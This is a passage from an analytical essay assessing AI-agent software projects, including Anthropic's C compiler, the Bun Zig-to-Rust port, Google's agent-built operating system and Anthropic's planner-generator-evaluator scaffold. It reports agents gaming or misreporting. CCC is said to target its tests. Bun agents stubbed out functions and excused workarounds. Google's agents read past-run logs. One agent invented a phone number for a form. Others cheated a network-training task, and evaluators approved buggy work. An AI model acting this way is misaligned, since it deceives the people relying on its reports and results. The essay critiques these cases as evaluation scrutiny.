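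Lattner's main technical criticism is that the agents seem to have aimed at passing tests instead of building general solutions. He lists a "toy" code generator, an optimiser that works by rereading assembly text, and a parser that handles errors badly. He also thinks CCC doesn't read the system's header files, which declare standard functions, and instead hard-codes the parts its tests need. He considers this the most serious flaw and expects CCC to do poorly outside its test suite.

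The claim about headers may be wrong, or at least too strong. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent comparison, quotes the error message from the project's first bug report, in which CCC failed to compile the "hello world" example from its own README. The message shows that CCC had opened the system's stdio.h and stopped because it couldn't find another header that stdio.h includes. Users on ordinary Linux installations ran into this error within hours of the release, so Lattner's wider worry about unfamiliar conditions was reasonable.

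### Programs outside the test suites

The best evidence on that worry comes from Regehr (2026), whose research group makes Csmith and YARPGen. These tools generate random C programs to expose compiler bugs, especially miscompilations. In a miscompilation, the compiler accepts a valid program but silently produces one that behaves wrongly. According to an earlier report on CCC's GitHub page, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

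These rates are much worse than a 99% pass rate, but a random program can combine many unusual operations, and one mistake anywhere makes it fail. Production compilers have failed such tests too. Yang, Chen and colleagues introduced Csmith in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) and reported that every compiler they tested had silently generated wrong code for valid programs.

Regehr tested CCC with YARPGen, shrank each failing program to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug. One bug involved a shortcut for division that only works for numbers that fit into a signed 32-bit integer. CCC also applied the shortcut to unsigned numbers, which can be about twice as large. After 11 such fixes, Regehr found no miscompilations in some 200,000 new YARPGen programs, or in about 200,000 Csmith programs run after that.

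The Csmith result is more informative because Codex had only worked on bugs that YARPGen had found. If CCC had been a collection of special cases for its original tests, fixing the failures found by one tool should have left many for the other to find. Regehr had thought it quite possible that CCC was too specialised to ever compile C in general, but it needed only 11 fairly small changes to handle the part of the language that these tools cover. Lattner was right that CCC did badly on unfamiliar programs, though its underlying design was more general than he feared.

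A different company's model repaired the compiler, and it could consult GCC and LLVM and work from Regehr's reduced examples, so the repaired compiler isn't evidence of what Opus 4.6 can do. Regehr also had to discard one bad fix. He compares the original bugs to those of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

CCC mostly produced correct output in smaller tests. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) tested it on short programs that use features such as function pointers and unusual floating-point values, and the results matched GCC's. Jones tried rare features from his book, and CCC handled many of them. It did much worse at rejecting invalid programs, accepting, for example, arithmetic on whole data structures, which C forbids. Jones blames the training data, which is mostly code that compiles. The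 agents' tests could equally be to blame, because a project like SQLite contains no such errors for a compiler to catch. Jones points to a free collection of tests for these rules. Giving it to the agents would show whether they could add the missing checks when the tests required them.

*CCC vs GCC* tested CCC on the Linux kernel and SQLite. CCC compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. The paper attributes these errors to faulty information in CCC's output. The result conflicts with Carlini's claim that CCC built a bootable Linux, but the setup may have differed from his, and he had said that Claude would keep changing the code after publication. The failed build doesn't refute his demonstration, but it shows that compiling every file without an error isn't enough to establish that CCC can build a working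 kernel.

SQLite compiled with CCC gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to finish a benchmark, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds it took when compiled with GCC without optimisation. A single query accounts for about 98% of the CCC build's time, and without that query the slowdown is roughly tenfold. *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found CCC's code 12% faster than unoptimised GCC code on another program, a simulated Turing machine, so Carlini's statement about efficiency has exceptions.

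The slow query may be a sign that CCC miscompiled SQLite. It took 158,000 times as long as with GCC, and *CCC vs GCC* attributes this to small delays compounding over a billion steps. But if every step takes ten times as long, the whole query takes only ten times as long. GCC's version also finished in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion steps. The CCC version therefore probably reached the same answer a different way, perhaps by searching a whole table where SQLite should have used an index. A test that checks only the answer would miss this.

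Tests of this kind would also miss other flaws that leave the compiled program's output correct. CCC accepts the usual optimisation settings, but *CCC vs GCC* found that they made no difference to the compiled program. Jones found code in CCC for a standard optimisation that removes repeated calculations, but the optimisation didn't happen in the examples he tried.

### Why a compiler suits this method

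Benj Edwards of Ars Technica argued in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* that a C compiler is a "near-ideal task" for AI agents because the specification is decades old and clear, thorough test suites already exist, and the agents can check their work against a trusted compiler. He pointed out that most software projects have none of these. Lattner added that compilers divide into well-known stages, each with a clear job, and that a compiler's output either works or doesn't.

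All this makes progress easy to check, but a compiler is still hard to write. Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't write one as capable as CCC in six months. He quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks writing CIL, a tool that has to read and interpret C code, and was still fixing bugs a year later. Necula had underestimated how many obscure cases the language has, especially in real programs.

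Necula also remarked that Linux developers paid no attention to the C standard and expected compilers to adapt to their code. The old and clear specification that Edwards mentions therefore covers only part of what a compiler must do to build the kernel. The rest depends on how GCC behaves, which Carlini's agents could learn from the tests, the model's training, or GCC itself.

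## The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. People download it over 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig. Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025, and Claude agents ported it to Rust in May 2026.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that about 50 Claude Code workflows ported 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He puts the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices, and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model. Bun's code is public, so outsiders can check much of his account, but nobody can check his estimate of a year.

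He wanted to leave Zig because of memory bugs. Zig programmers have to write the code that frees memory, while JavaScript frees it automatically. Combining the two had caused many leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes and inserts much of the cleanup code.

Bun uses JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine in Apple's Safari browser, along with other C and C++ libraries such as SQLite. The port kept these libraries, so the agents did not have to write a JavaScript engine.

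### Six days, eleven days and 960,000 lines

The port began on May 3, and Sumner merged it into Bun's main code eleven days later, on May 14. Some earlier reports gave six days. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, Sumner posted five days before the merge that 99.8% of the existing tests passed on one kind of Linux. Vanek, in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, writes that it took six days to reach that figure. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026) claims that the code was also merged within six days, but its timeline runs from May 4 to May 14. The agents spent the remaining days on the last failing tests and the other platforms.

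The line counts differ because some describe the Zig code and others the Rust code. Sumner's count of 535,496 lines covers the Zig code, excluding comments. A commenter in *Few big popular projects use Zig, if they start to move away* mentioned 960,000 lines that nobody understands, which must be the Rust code. *Bun 1.4*, an article about the port, gives about 682,000 lines of Rust without the AI-generated comments, while Vanek reports that the merge added 1,009,257 lines in all. The commenter's figure is between these two, so it probably includes comments.

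### From a porting guide to six platforms

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide of about 600 lines. One rule required the agents to keep Bun's existing callback system, and another banned several popular Rust libraries.

Rust also requires code to make clear how long each piece of memory stays in use, which Zig leaves to the programmer to track. Sumner had agents trace every field of every data structure through the code and propose a lifetime for it. Two more agents looked for errors in each proposal, and the results went into a table for later agents to consult. Sumner read both documents himself.

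He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. One agent wrote the Rust version of a file, two reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers' only job was to find reasons the code was wrong, and they didn't see the writer's reasoning. In a later example, a reviewer noticed that Rust code that had compiled without an error would free memory while another library was still using it, and that the library would then free it again.

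When Sumner started the workflow on all the files, the agents began undoing each other's work within two minutes, because they shared one copy of the code and used Git commands that affected all of it. He had Claude ban those commands and split the work across four copies, with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

The first attempts to compile the code produced about 16,000 errors. A workflow ran the compiler on one section of the program at a time, grouped the errors by file, and gave them to the agents as a list of tasks. Gergely Orosz reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents worked on the errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m. while the team slept. The 64 agents had thousands of separate errors to work on, unlike Carlini's 16, which had all run into the same kernel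 bug.

Some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and says both habits stopped within a few hours.

Once the program compiled, the agents fixed its crashes one command at a time and then ran the test suite in batches of about 100 files. Finally, they ran the whole suite on six combinations of operating system and processor. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Windows was the last system to pass.

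Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, read their output, and had Claude change the process when it produced bad code. At Cursor, Lin could change his instructions only between runs. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port by arguing that Sumner followed a careful engineering procedure instead of relying on a single prompt. This is a good answer to the charge of recklessness, but it also gives Sumner much of the credit.

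### What the Zig source had already settled

A team building a new runtime has to decide what the runtime should do, how to divide it into parts and how those parts should communicate. Bun's developers had already made nearly all of these decisions in the Zig code. An agent assigned a file could see from it exactly what the Rust version had to do, including odd behaviour that isn't in any specification. The port also didn't need a planner like Cursor's, because the work was already divided into 1,448 files.

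Memorisation matters less for the Bun port than for Anthropic's compiler project. The agents on the compiler project could run GCC to find out which files their compiler had got wrong, but they couldn't read GCC's source during the run, so they had to find a design themselves or remember one. The model used for the Bun port had probably seen Bun's Zig code in training, but the agents could read that code anyway, and there was no Rust version to remember.

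Sumner made the job still closer to translation by asking for Rust that looked as if a program had converted it from Zig. The team would make it more natural later. He also chose to port everything at once, because he had started Bun by porting another project's code from Go to Zig by hand and had learned that a gradual port creates a lot of temporary code.

The port still required some design work, including on the lifetimes and on how to divide the code into separately compiled sections. The Zig program compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 sections so that the Rust would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow two sections to depend on each other, and he hadn't prepared enough for this, so agents worked out where the interdependent code should go and moved it.

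The Bun agents produced 690 million output tokens for about a million added lines, or roughly 680 a line, compared with 1,400 a line for the compiler, CCC. This rough comparison fits the idea that copying a design takes less work than coming up with one, but the models and scaffolds also differed.

Orosz thinks others could repeat the method if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite, and are willing to spend a lot on tokens. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at hard, focused tasks with "clear reward functions", meaning clear signals of success. A port with a good test suite is such a task.

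Sumner reports no attempt with an older model, so it is unclear how much the newer one contributed. The Zig source, the porting guide and the tests are public, so somebody with the budget could test an older Claude model on the same port. The result would also depend on how much help the model got from its supervisor, and Sumner was an attentive one.

### One test suite for two programs

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with added type information. Each test runs a small program on Bun and checks what happens, so the same tests work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in a translated test could have hidden the same mistake in the program. Willison (2026) pointed out that the TypeScript tests could serve as a conformance suite for the new version.

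The test suite has 60,624 tests on Debian Linux, with 1,386,826 individual checks. Sumner says that the whole suite passed on all platforms before the merge, that he confirmed the tests were running, and that nobody skipped or deleted any.

He doesn't quite say that nobody edited a test. He describes one that nests tables 25,000 levels deep in TOML, a configuration file format, and passes only if Bun reports an error. The Rust version uses less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The team must have changed either the test or the program to make the test pass. Editing this test would have been harmless, but only a comparison of the test files before and after the port would show whether the team edited any others.

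### Kelley's objection to the test evidence

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust.

A port succeeds if it behaves like the original, even if it carries over bugs that the tests missed in the Zig version. But where the tests didn't cover the Zig code, they don't cover the Rust code either, and an agent can easily make new mistakes there. Sumner reports that by July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but no longer did, and that the full test suite had missed all of them.

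One bug came from a check that looks almost identical in the two languages. Zig's assert runs the code inside it in every version of the program. The agents replaced it with Rust's debug_assert!, which is left out of the version users get, along with any code inside it. In one place that code also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading sometimes broke for users but worked in the developers' version.

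Jiacai Liu (2026) predicted a different kind of failure, arguing that AI translates each function correctly but misses rules that hold across the whole program and may exist only in the developers' heads. Sumner says most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in the reloading bug. These are mistakes in translating individual lines, so they give Liu's prediction little support. The mistakes he predicted may take longer to find, however, because they often appear only when several things happen at once.

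Kelley's word "unreviewed" is fair if it refers to review by people. Sumner compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side, but a person would have had to read more than one line a second, day and night, to get through the million added lines in 11 days. Two Claude reviewers checked every line before the agents saved it and caught real bugs, but Sumner doesn't say how many they missed. If they were copies of the model that wrote the code, they may well overlook the same kinds of bugs.

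Fuzzing, or testing with random inputs, could find bugs that the test suite doesn't cover. Sumner says his team fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, while Kelley says the Bun team told him in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Both could be right if the fuzzing began after those calls. Since the merge, the team has fuzzed all of Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. Sumner says this has led to around 15 fixes.

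Kelley also disputes some of the benefits credited to Rust. Sumner attributes a 2–5% speed gain to optimisation across C++ and Rust code, but Kelley replies that Zig had supported this kind of optimisation all along. He adds that much of the work to make Bun smaller was unrelated to the change of language. Sumner's account partly supports this, since it lists several later size reductions separately from those of the port. Any comparison of the last Zig release with the first Rust one therefore mixes the effects of the language with those of other improvements.

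Kelley had fallen out with Sumner long before the port, so he is not neutral either. Even so, he writes that he hadn't thought the technology was good enough for the port, "but he [Sumner] did it".

### Thirteen thousand unsafe blocks

Rust programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe to allow operations whose safety the compiler can't check, such as calls to C and C++ libraries. *Bun 1.4* reports 13,044 such blocks in the port, and an average of about 73 in hand-written Rust projects of similar size. Its list of figures gives no basis for the average, and few projects of Bun's size depend so heavily on C++.

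Some critics compared Bun with Deno, another JavaScript runtime written in Rust. In *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, a commenter who has done paid work for Deno replied that the comparison probably missed the code connecting Deno to its JavaScript engine, because that code is in a separate repository. The commenter still thought much of Bun's unsafe code was unnecessary, but expected most regressions to come from elsewhere.

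Sumner says that about 4% of the Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and that 78% of those blocks are a single line handling a C++ pointer or a call to a C library. Bun therefore hasn't yet gained all the protection that was the reason for choosing Rust. But the count isn't evidence that the port made Bun less safe, because the Zig version did the same risky things without labelling them. Sumner notes that Zig has no equivalent of the unsafe marker.

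Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a bug report from the day after the merge, which showed that ordinary Rust code could create a file path, free the memory that held it and then read the path anyway. An unsafe block inside the path code hid the problem from the compiler, so a programmer could make this mistake without a warning. The report did not show that Bun had ever made it. Miri, which checks a program as it runs, can detect such errors if a test triggers them. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists Miri-related fixes in the week of the merge, and by July the team was running Miri automatically on a growing part of the code.

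### In use since June

Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 17, two months before that version's first stable release. Sumner says that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which is evidence from outside Anthropic that it contained the Rust version.

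Production use is a good check on the tests because users run programs written without Bun's test suite in mind. If the port had broken something common, Claude Code's many users would probably have noticed quickly. But Claude Code is one application and uses only some of Bun's features. Anthropic also hasn't published crash rates for the two versions, which would be better evidence than a lack of complaints.

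Prisma, a database company, provides evidence from outside Anthropic. Under real load on Bun 1.3, its hosting service had memory leaks and database connections that couldn't recover after a virtual machine was paused and restarted. Prisma tested the Rust version against the same failures, and it handled them without problems. Prisma then launched the service on the Rust version and has offered the service to all customers since August. The Zig version had these failures despite passing its tests, so Prisma's result is more informative than another pass on the same test suite would be.

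Before the stable release, the Bun team also used the Zig version as a reference for correct behavior. According to Bun's announcement of version 1.4, a Claude Code session continuously compared the new version's outputs with those of the last Zig release and of Node.js, the runtime Bun is meant to replace. If the session tries the right inputs, this can reveal differences that the test suite misses.

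Version 1.4 came out on August 20. Its first update, version 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues, but the release notes don't separate those caused by the port from those inherited from the Zig version or introduced with new features. Version 1.4.2 fixed two bugs listed in its notes as regressions. One made some bundled programs fail to load, and the other kept memory in use for too long. Both first appeared in version 1.4.1, so neither came from the original port. Running each bug report's example on the last Zig release would help separate new failures from inherited ones for features that both versions have.

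## Google's $916 operating system and its missing disclosures

On May 19, 2026, five days after Sumner merged the Rust version of Bun, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system. An operating system is the software that starts a computer, shares its memory and processor among programs, and lets them use the disk, screen and keyboard. Google used the project to promote two products it was launching, a new model called Gemini 3.5 Flash and version 2.0 of its coding-agent app, Antigravity.

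*Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) reports that the agents worked from scratch and "from a single prompt". The scaffold started 93 sub-agents, which called the model 15,314 times and used over 2.6 billion tokens. This would cost $916.92 at Google's prices for outside developers. Google published a short video of the work but not the prompt, the code or the logs (records of what the agents did), so outsiders can't examine the system the way they examined Anthropic's compiler and Bun.

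### A system that runs Doom

According to Google, the agents wrote the kernel (the core of the system), the file system, and the video and keyboard drivers. The system could run FreeDoom, a free version of the game Doom. It did not support floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions, or sandboxing, which isolates programs from one another. Google called it a "barebones functional OS" and noted that many computer science students build one as undergraduates. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn’t just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026) called the system "not a toy demo".

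Running Doom is a meaningful test because the system has to load a large program, manage its memory, draw pictures quickly and respond to key presses. But it doesn't test the missing floating-point feature. Doom dates from 1993, when many PCs had no floating-point hardware, so it does its arithmetic with whole numbers.

Google also showed the system live at its developer conference. In a transcript of the talk, FindTube's *Google's New AI Built an Entire Operating System from Scratch*, the presenter says the agents took 12 hours and wrote every line of code. He then tries to start Doom, which fails because the system has no video and keyboard drivers. He pastes in a second, prepared prompt, an agent writes over 100 lines of code, and Doom runs. Google may have removed the drivers to make the demonstration more impressive, or the single prompt may have produced a system that couldn't yet run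 Doom. It's unclear which happened, because Google's written account mentions only one prompt.

### Thousands of lines behind a single prompt

Within days, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues published a critique. They call the "single prompt" claim misleading because Google disclosed halfway through its account that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines".

The critics seem to have misread this sentence. Google was describing how it had organised the team of agents, and elsewhere it calls the request for the operating system "a single high-level prompt", so the thousands of lines are probably standing instructions in the scaffold. But the model had to read those instructions too, so a version of the critics' objection still holds. Google counted only the text a user would type, leaving out the instructions its engineers had already supplied.

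How much this matters depends on what the instructions contain. Telling an agent to check another agent's work for unusual cases would help with almost any program, but explaining the order in which a kernel should set up memory and start its first process would supply part of the solution. Anyone can read Sumner's porting guide for Bun, which is about 600 lines long, to see how much he decided in advance. Google's instructions were several times as long, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the design they contained.

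The scaffold had seven kinds of agent. A Sentinel took the user's request and started an Orchestrator, which split the work into milestones and assigned it to the others. Explorers planned, Workers wrote and tested code, Reviewers checked it, and Critics tried to break it. An Auditor looked for cheating, such as test answers typed into the code. After starting a certain number of sub-agents, the Orchestrator saved its notes and handed over to a fresh copy of itself so that its context window wouldn't fill up. A timer checked whether each agent was still making progress, and the Sentinel replaced any that had stalled.

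Rabanser and colleagues ask whether Google tailored this scaffold to building an operating system. Google says it has released the same setup to subscribers as the command /teamwork-preview. It also says the agents used the setup to build a photo editor, a messaging app and a small version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Google gives no test results for any of these.

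Better evidence came on August 31, when Google (2026) reported results from an updated version of the setup with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents had built a processor simulator and contributed speed improvements to two open-source libraries, Eigen and ParlayHash. A scaffold that worked only for operating systems wouldn't have produced these results. But the newer model may have needed less help, and the instructions Google used in May could still have included advice on operating systems.

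Google gives the model most of the credit. It says the result shows how "intrinsically intelligent" its models have become, and that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't do the task. It doesn't say how often it tried the older model or how far that model got. The conference presenter said Google had "co-optimized" Gemini 3.5 Flash with Antigravity's scaffold. If the older model ran in the same scaffold, it was using a setup adapted to its successor, which may explain some of the difference between them.

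### The run that finished too quickly

Google says nobody gave the agents guidance or corrections during the final run. Rabanser and colleagues object that Google never defines what counts as either. A person could have restarted a crashed agent, approved a command or answered a question without Google counting it as guidance.

Google did volunteer that an earlier run had gone wrong. The first time the agents got the whole system to build, they finished suspiciously fast. The team discovered that they had been reading conversations from past runs that it had forgotten to delete. It added protections against cheating and started again, and the new run produced the system that Google announced.

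This means there were at least four runs: two or more "past runs", the one that involved cheating, and the one that succeeded. Google doesn't give the total. The team learned from at least one of the failures, since it changed the scaffold afterwards. The $916.92 covers only the final run, not the earlier ones or the engineers' time.

Clearing old conversations doesn't stop a model from reusing code it saw in training. Google itself asks whether the result was "real intelligence or just regurgitation". It answers that the agents also built AlphaZero, but public versions of AlphaZero exist too. The critics point out that Google didn't report comparing the agents' code with existing programs. Google also doesn't say whether the agents could search the web. The Auditor probably wouldn't have noticed borrowed code, because it was looking for faked results and a copied file system would still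 work.

A similarity analysis would find close copies, but it might miss a familiar design reproduced in new code, as Lattner thought Claude had done with LLVM. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an operating system may be relatively easy for a model that has seen many of them, in which case success would be weak evidence that it can write novel software.

### One success in an unknown number of tries

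If a setup succeeds one time in ten, a company that tries it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success to announce (the setup's pass@10). At $916.92 per try, the company would spend an average of about $9,170 for each success, ten times the announced price.

The number of tries also affects how confident a reader should be that the setup is reliable. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the setup works nine times in ten or only one time in ten. If the company tried once and succeeded, the reader can be 90% confident that the setup is the reliable one. If the company was prepared to try ten times and announce any success, the reader should be only about 61% confident, because a reliable setup was almost certain to succeed at least once, but an unreliable one also had a 65% chance of doing so.

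This can happen even if no company hides anything. If ten companies each try an ambitious project once, with a one in ten chance of success, there is again a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The public is unlikely to hear about the projects that fail.

Google's runs weren't independent, because the team fixed problems between runs. The final setup may therefore be much more reliable than the early failures suggest. If so, people made it more reliable by watching the agents fail, and the announcement should describe that work.

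### What the critics accept

Rabanser and colleagues credit Google with reporting an exact cost and token count, which many companies leave out. They also recognise that expecting scientific rigour from what is effectively a press release is unrealistic. They think the project adds to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods "without getting stuck or confused".

A commenter on their article asked how they could conclude this from an account they had just said could not be checked. The objection is fair, especially since Google built a timer to replace agents that got stuck. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a team of agents can keep working when the scaffold replaces the ones that fail. Cursor's and Anthropic's projects also support this claim, and their code is public.

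Google doesn't appear to have replied. Its August post reports further successes but doesn't mention the critique.

### What a reader needs to know

The critics belong to a larger group that had already surveyed ten such projects, including Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks, may help it past incidental obstacles, and judge the result mainly by studying what the agent did. The group thinks these evaluations can give early warning of what agents will soon do cheaply and often. But almost every evaluation it found lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside the results.

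The group also ran its own evaluation, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers reported two earlier trial runs and about eight hours of setup work. In the main run, people stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or technical faults, and the fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of its login details. Apple approved the app, although its sound switch does nothing.

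Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating what a project measures, recording interventions, studying and releasing logs, monitoring agents during the run, doing trial runs, and reporting costs. Combined with the objections to Google's account, this suggests that a reader needs to know:

- What the project was meant to show. Anthropic's compiler was impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks, but much less so as a replacement for GCC. People who argued about it were often judging different things.
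- All the instructions that people wrote, including those in the scaffold, because they may contain design decisions that readers would otherwise credit to the model.
- Whether the scaffold was made for the task. In a later study by the same group, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers used two general-purpose scaffolds and made only changes that would help with AI research in general.
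- How many runs there were, including trial runs and failures, and what people changed between them. A success on the first try is much better evidence of reliability than a success on the tenth.
- When, why and how people stepped in during the run. In one project in the survey, Claude Code and Codex both had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Left alone, both cheated. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded.
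- What the whole project cost and where the money went. The iPhone app cost about $1,000, but the agent spent only $25 of this on building and submitting it, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. For Cursor's browser, the survey gives a cost of $10,000 to $50,000, while Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of several million dollars.
- What existing code or answers the agents could have used. The later study took its research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents could neither remember the answers nor look them up. With a familiar kind of program, developers can at least compare the code with public versions and screen for memorisation, as the makers of the benchmark MirrorCode do.
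- What the code and logs contain. The finished iPhone app gave no sign that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the researchers found this only in the logs. Benchmarks such as ProgramBench can measure how often agents cheat across many tasks, but a reader of a single project has to rely on its logs.

The survey describes the human role in Cursor's browser as "setup-only". That fits the final week, but in the earlier weeks Lin watched runs fail and rewrote the instructions. The group's own app project had only one full run, so it shows that an agent can get an app published but not how often one would succeed.

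Kapoor and colleagues say that projects like these can't reliably rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents, and that nobody can afford to repeat such projects hundreds of times. But at Google's stated price, ten more runs of the operating system project would cost about $9,200, less than half of what Anthropic spent on its compiler. With the prompt and scaffold unchanged, those runs would give a rough success rate. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times each in this scaffold and a simpler one would help show how much of the improvement came from the new model.

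## The same model under different scaffolds

Google did not report how much of the task Gemini 3.5 Flash can complete without a scaffold of seven kinds of agent. Researchers could find out with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a setup, keep the rest the same and compare the results. If they change only the scaffold, a difference that persists over repeated runs can't be due to a better model.

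*Harness design for long-running application development*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, gives one detailed example of agents building whole applications. In it, the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes having Claude build web applications from prompts of one to four sentences. Cursor's agents had the web's official specifications, Carlini's had test suites and GCC, and Sumner's had Bun's Zig code. Rajasekaran gave his agents no comparable specification, test suite or existing program, so they had to decide during the run what the application should do and whether it worked, though Claude had probably seen similar programs in training.

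### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Rajasekaran noticed that agents lose track of long tasks and praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. His scaffold divides the job among three agents to deal with both problems.

The planner turns the short prompt into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical details, because a mistake in them would affect everything built on top. The generator then writes the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what to build and how to check it, and revises the plan until the evaluator accepts it. After the sprint, the evaluator opens the application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is too low, the evaluator returns the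 work to the generator with a list of faults.

The agents therefore check their work against a specification that the same model wrote, so they could miss a misreading like that of -2^2 in the calculator, although the evaluator can find faults such as a button that does nothing.

Early versions of the evaluator found real bugs, rated them unimportant and approved the work anyway. Rajasekaran read the logs for assessments he disagreed with and rewrote the evaluator's instructions over several rounds. The finished scaffold therefore contains some of his judgment about software, much as Carlini's tests contained what Carlini had learned about Claude's mistakes.

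### Twenty minutes against six hours

Rajasekaran asked for a program to make 2D retro games, with a level editor, an editor for characters and objects, and a mode for playing the games. Claude Opus 4.5 built it once as a single agent and once in the full scaffold. Anthropic reports the time and cost of each run.

| | Single agent | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
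| Plan | None beyond the prompt | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Playing a game | Characters appear but ignore the controls | Characters move, with some faults |

The single agent's program looked fine until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed this. The full scaffold's version was playable, although his character sank into a platform and then got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The evaluator had caught many smaller bugs during development, including a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles that placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging.

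The full scaffold also cost 22 times as much and ran 18 times as long, so some of the improvement may come from working longer rather than from the scaffold itself. Rajasekaran doesn't report spending the same $200 on the single agent, either by running it 22 times and keeping the best program or by putting it in a loop like Carlini's and telling it to keep testing and fixing.

The published comparison also rests on one application from each setup. Rajasekaran says he ran prompts through both, but he describes only this pair, and he judged the results himself, knowing which setup had produced each. Another single-agent run might have produced a playable game. Still, whether the characters move is a question of fact. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, his colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) plausibly attribute the difference to the evaluator, which started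 the game and tried to play it.

### Removing parts for a newer model

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a scaffold is based on an assumption that the model can't do something alone, and that these assumptions become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, so an earlier scaffold restarted the agent with an empty window and written notes. This behavior was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so he dropped the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also places the change between those two models. Prabaker and Wilson, however, said in their talk that Opus 4.5 still behaved this way and that the behavior went away with Opus 4.6. Neither Rajasekaran's article nor the account of the talk gives success rates with and without restarts, which would settle the disagreement.

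He first tried to simplify the three-agent scaffold by cutting most of it at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which cuts had caused this, so he began removing one part at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 4.6. With the new model, he removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. He also moved the evaluator's checks from the end of every sprint to the end of the build. He kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

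He tested the smaller scaffold on a different prompt, for a music production program that runs in a browser. According to Anthropic, the run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70, including $0.46 for the planner and $10.39 for the evaluator. The evaluator also added $42.77 in building costs, because its criticism led to two more rounds of building. It first found that users couldn't move pieces of music along the timeline, and then that the record button recorded nothing. The finished program worked, though it was far from professional. The songs made with it were poor, and the evaluator couldn't help with that because Claude can't hear.

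According to the account of Prabaker and Wilson's talk, the fall from $200 to about $125 should not be read as the saving from a better model or a simpler scaffold, because the two runs built different programs. The model and the scaffold also changed, and Rajasekaran had written new instructions on how to add AI features. To separate these effects, he would need to give both models the same prompt, with and without sprints, as in the table of old and new models and scaffolds near the start. His judgment that Opus 4.6 can do without sprints is credible, since he watched it happen. His view that Opus 4.5 needed them has less support, because he describes no run in which he removed only the sprints from that model's scaffold.

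### Two parts that do the same job

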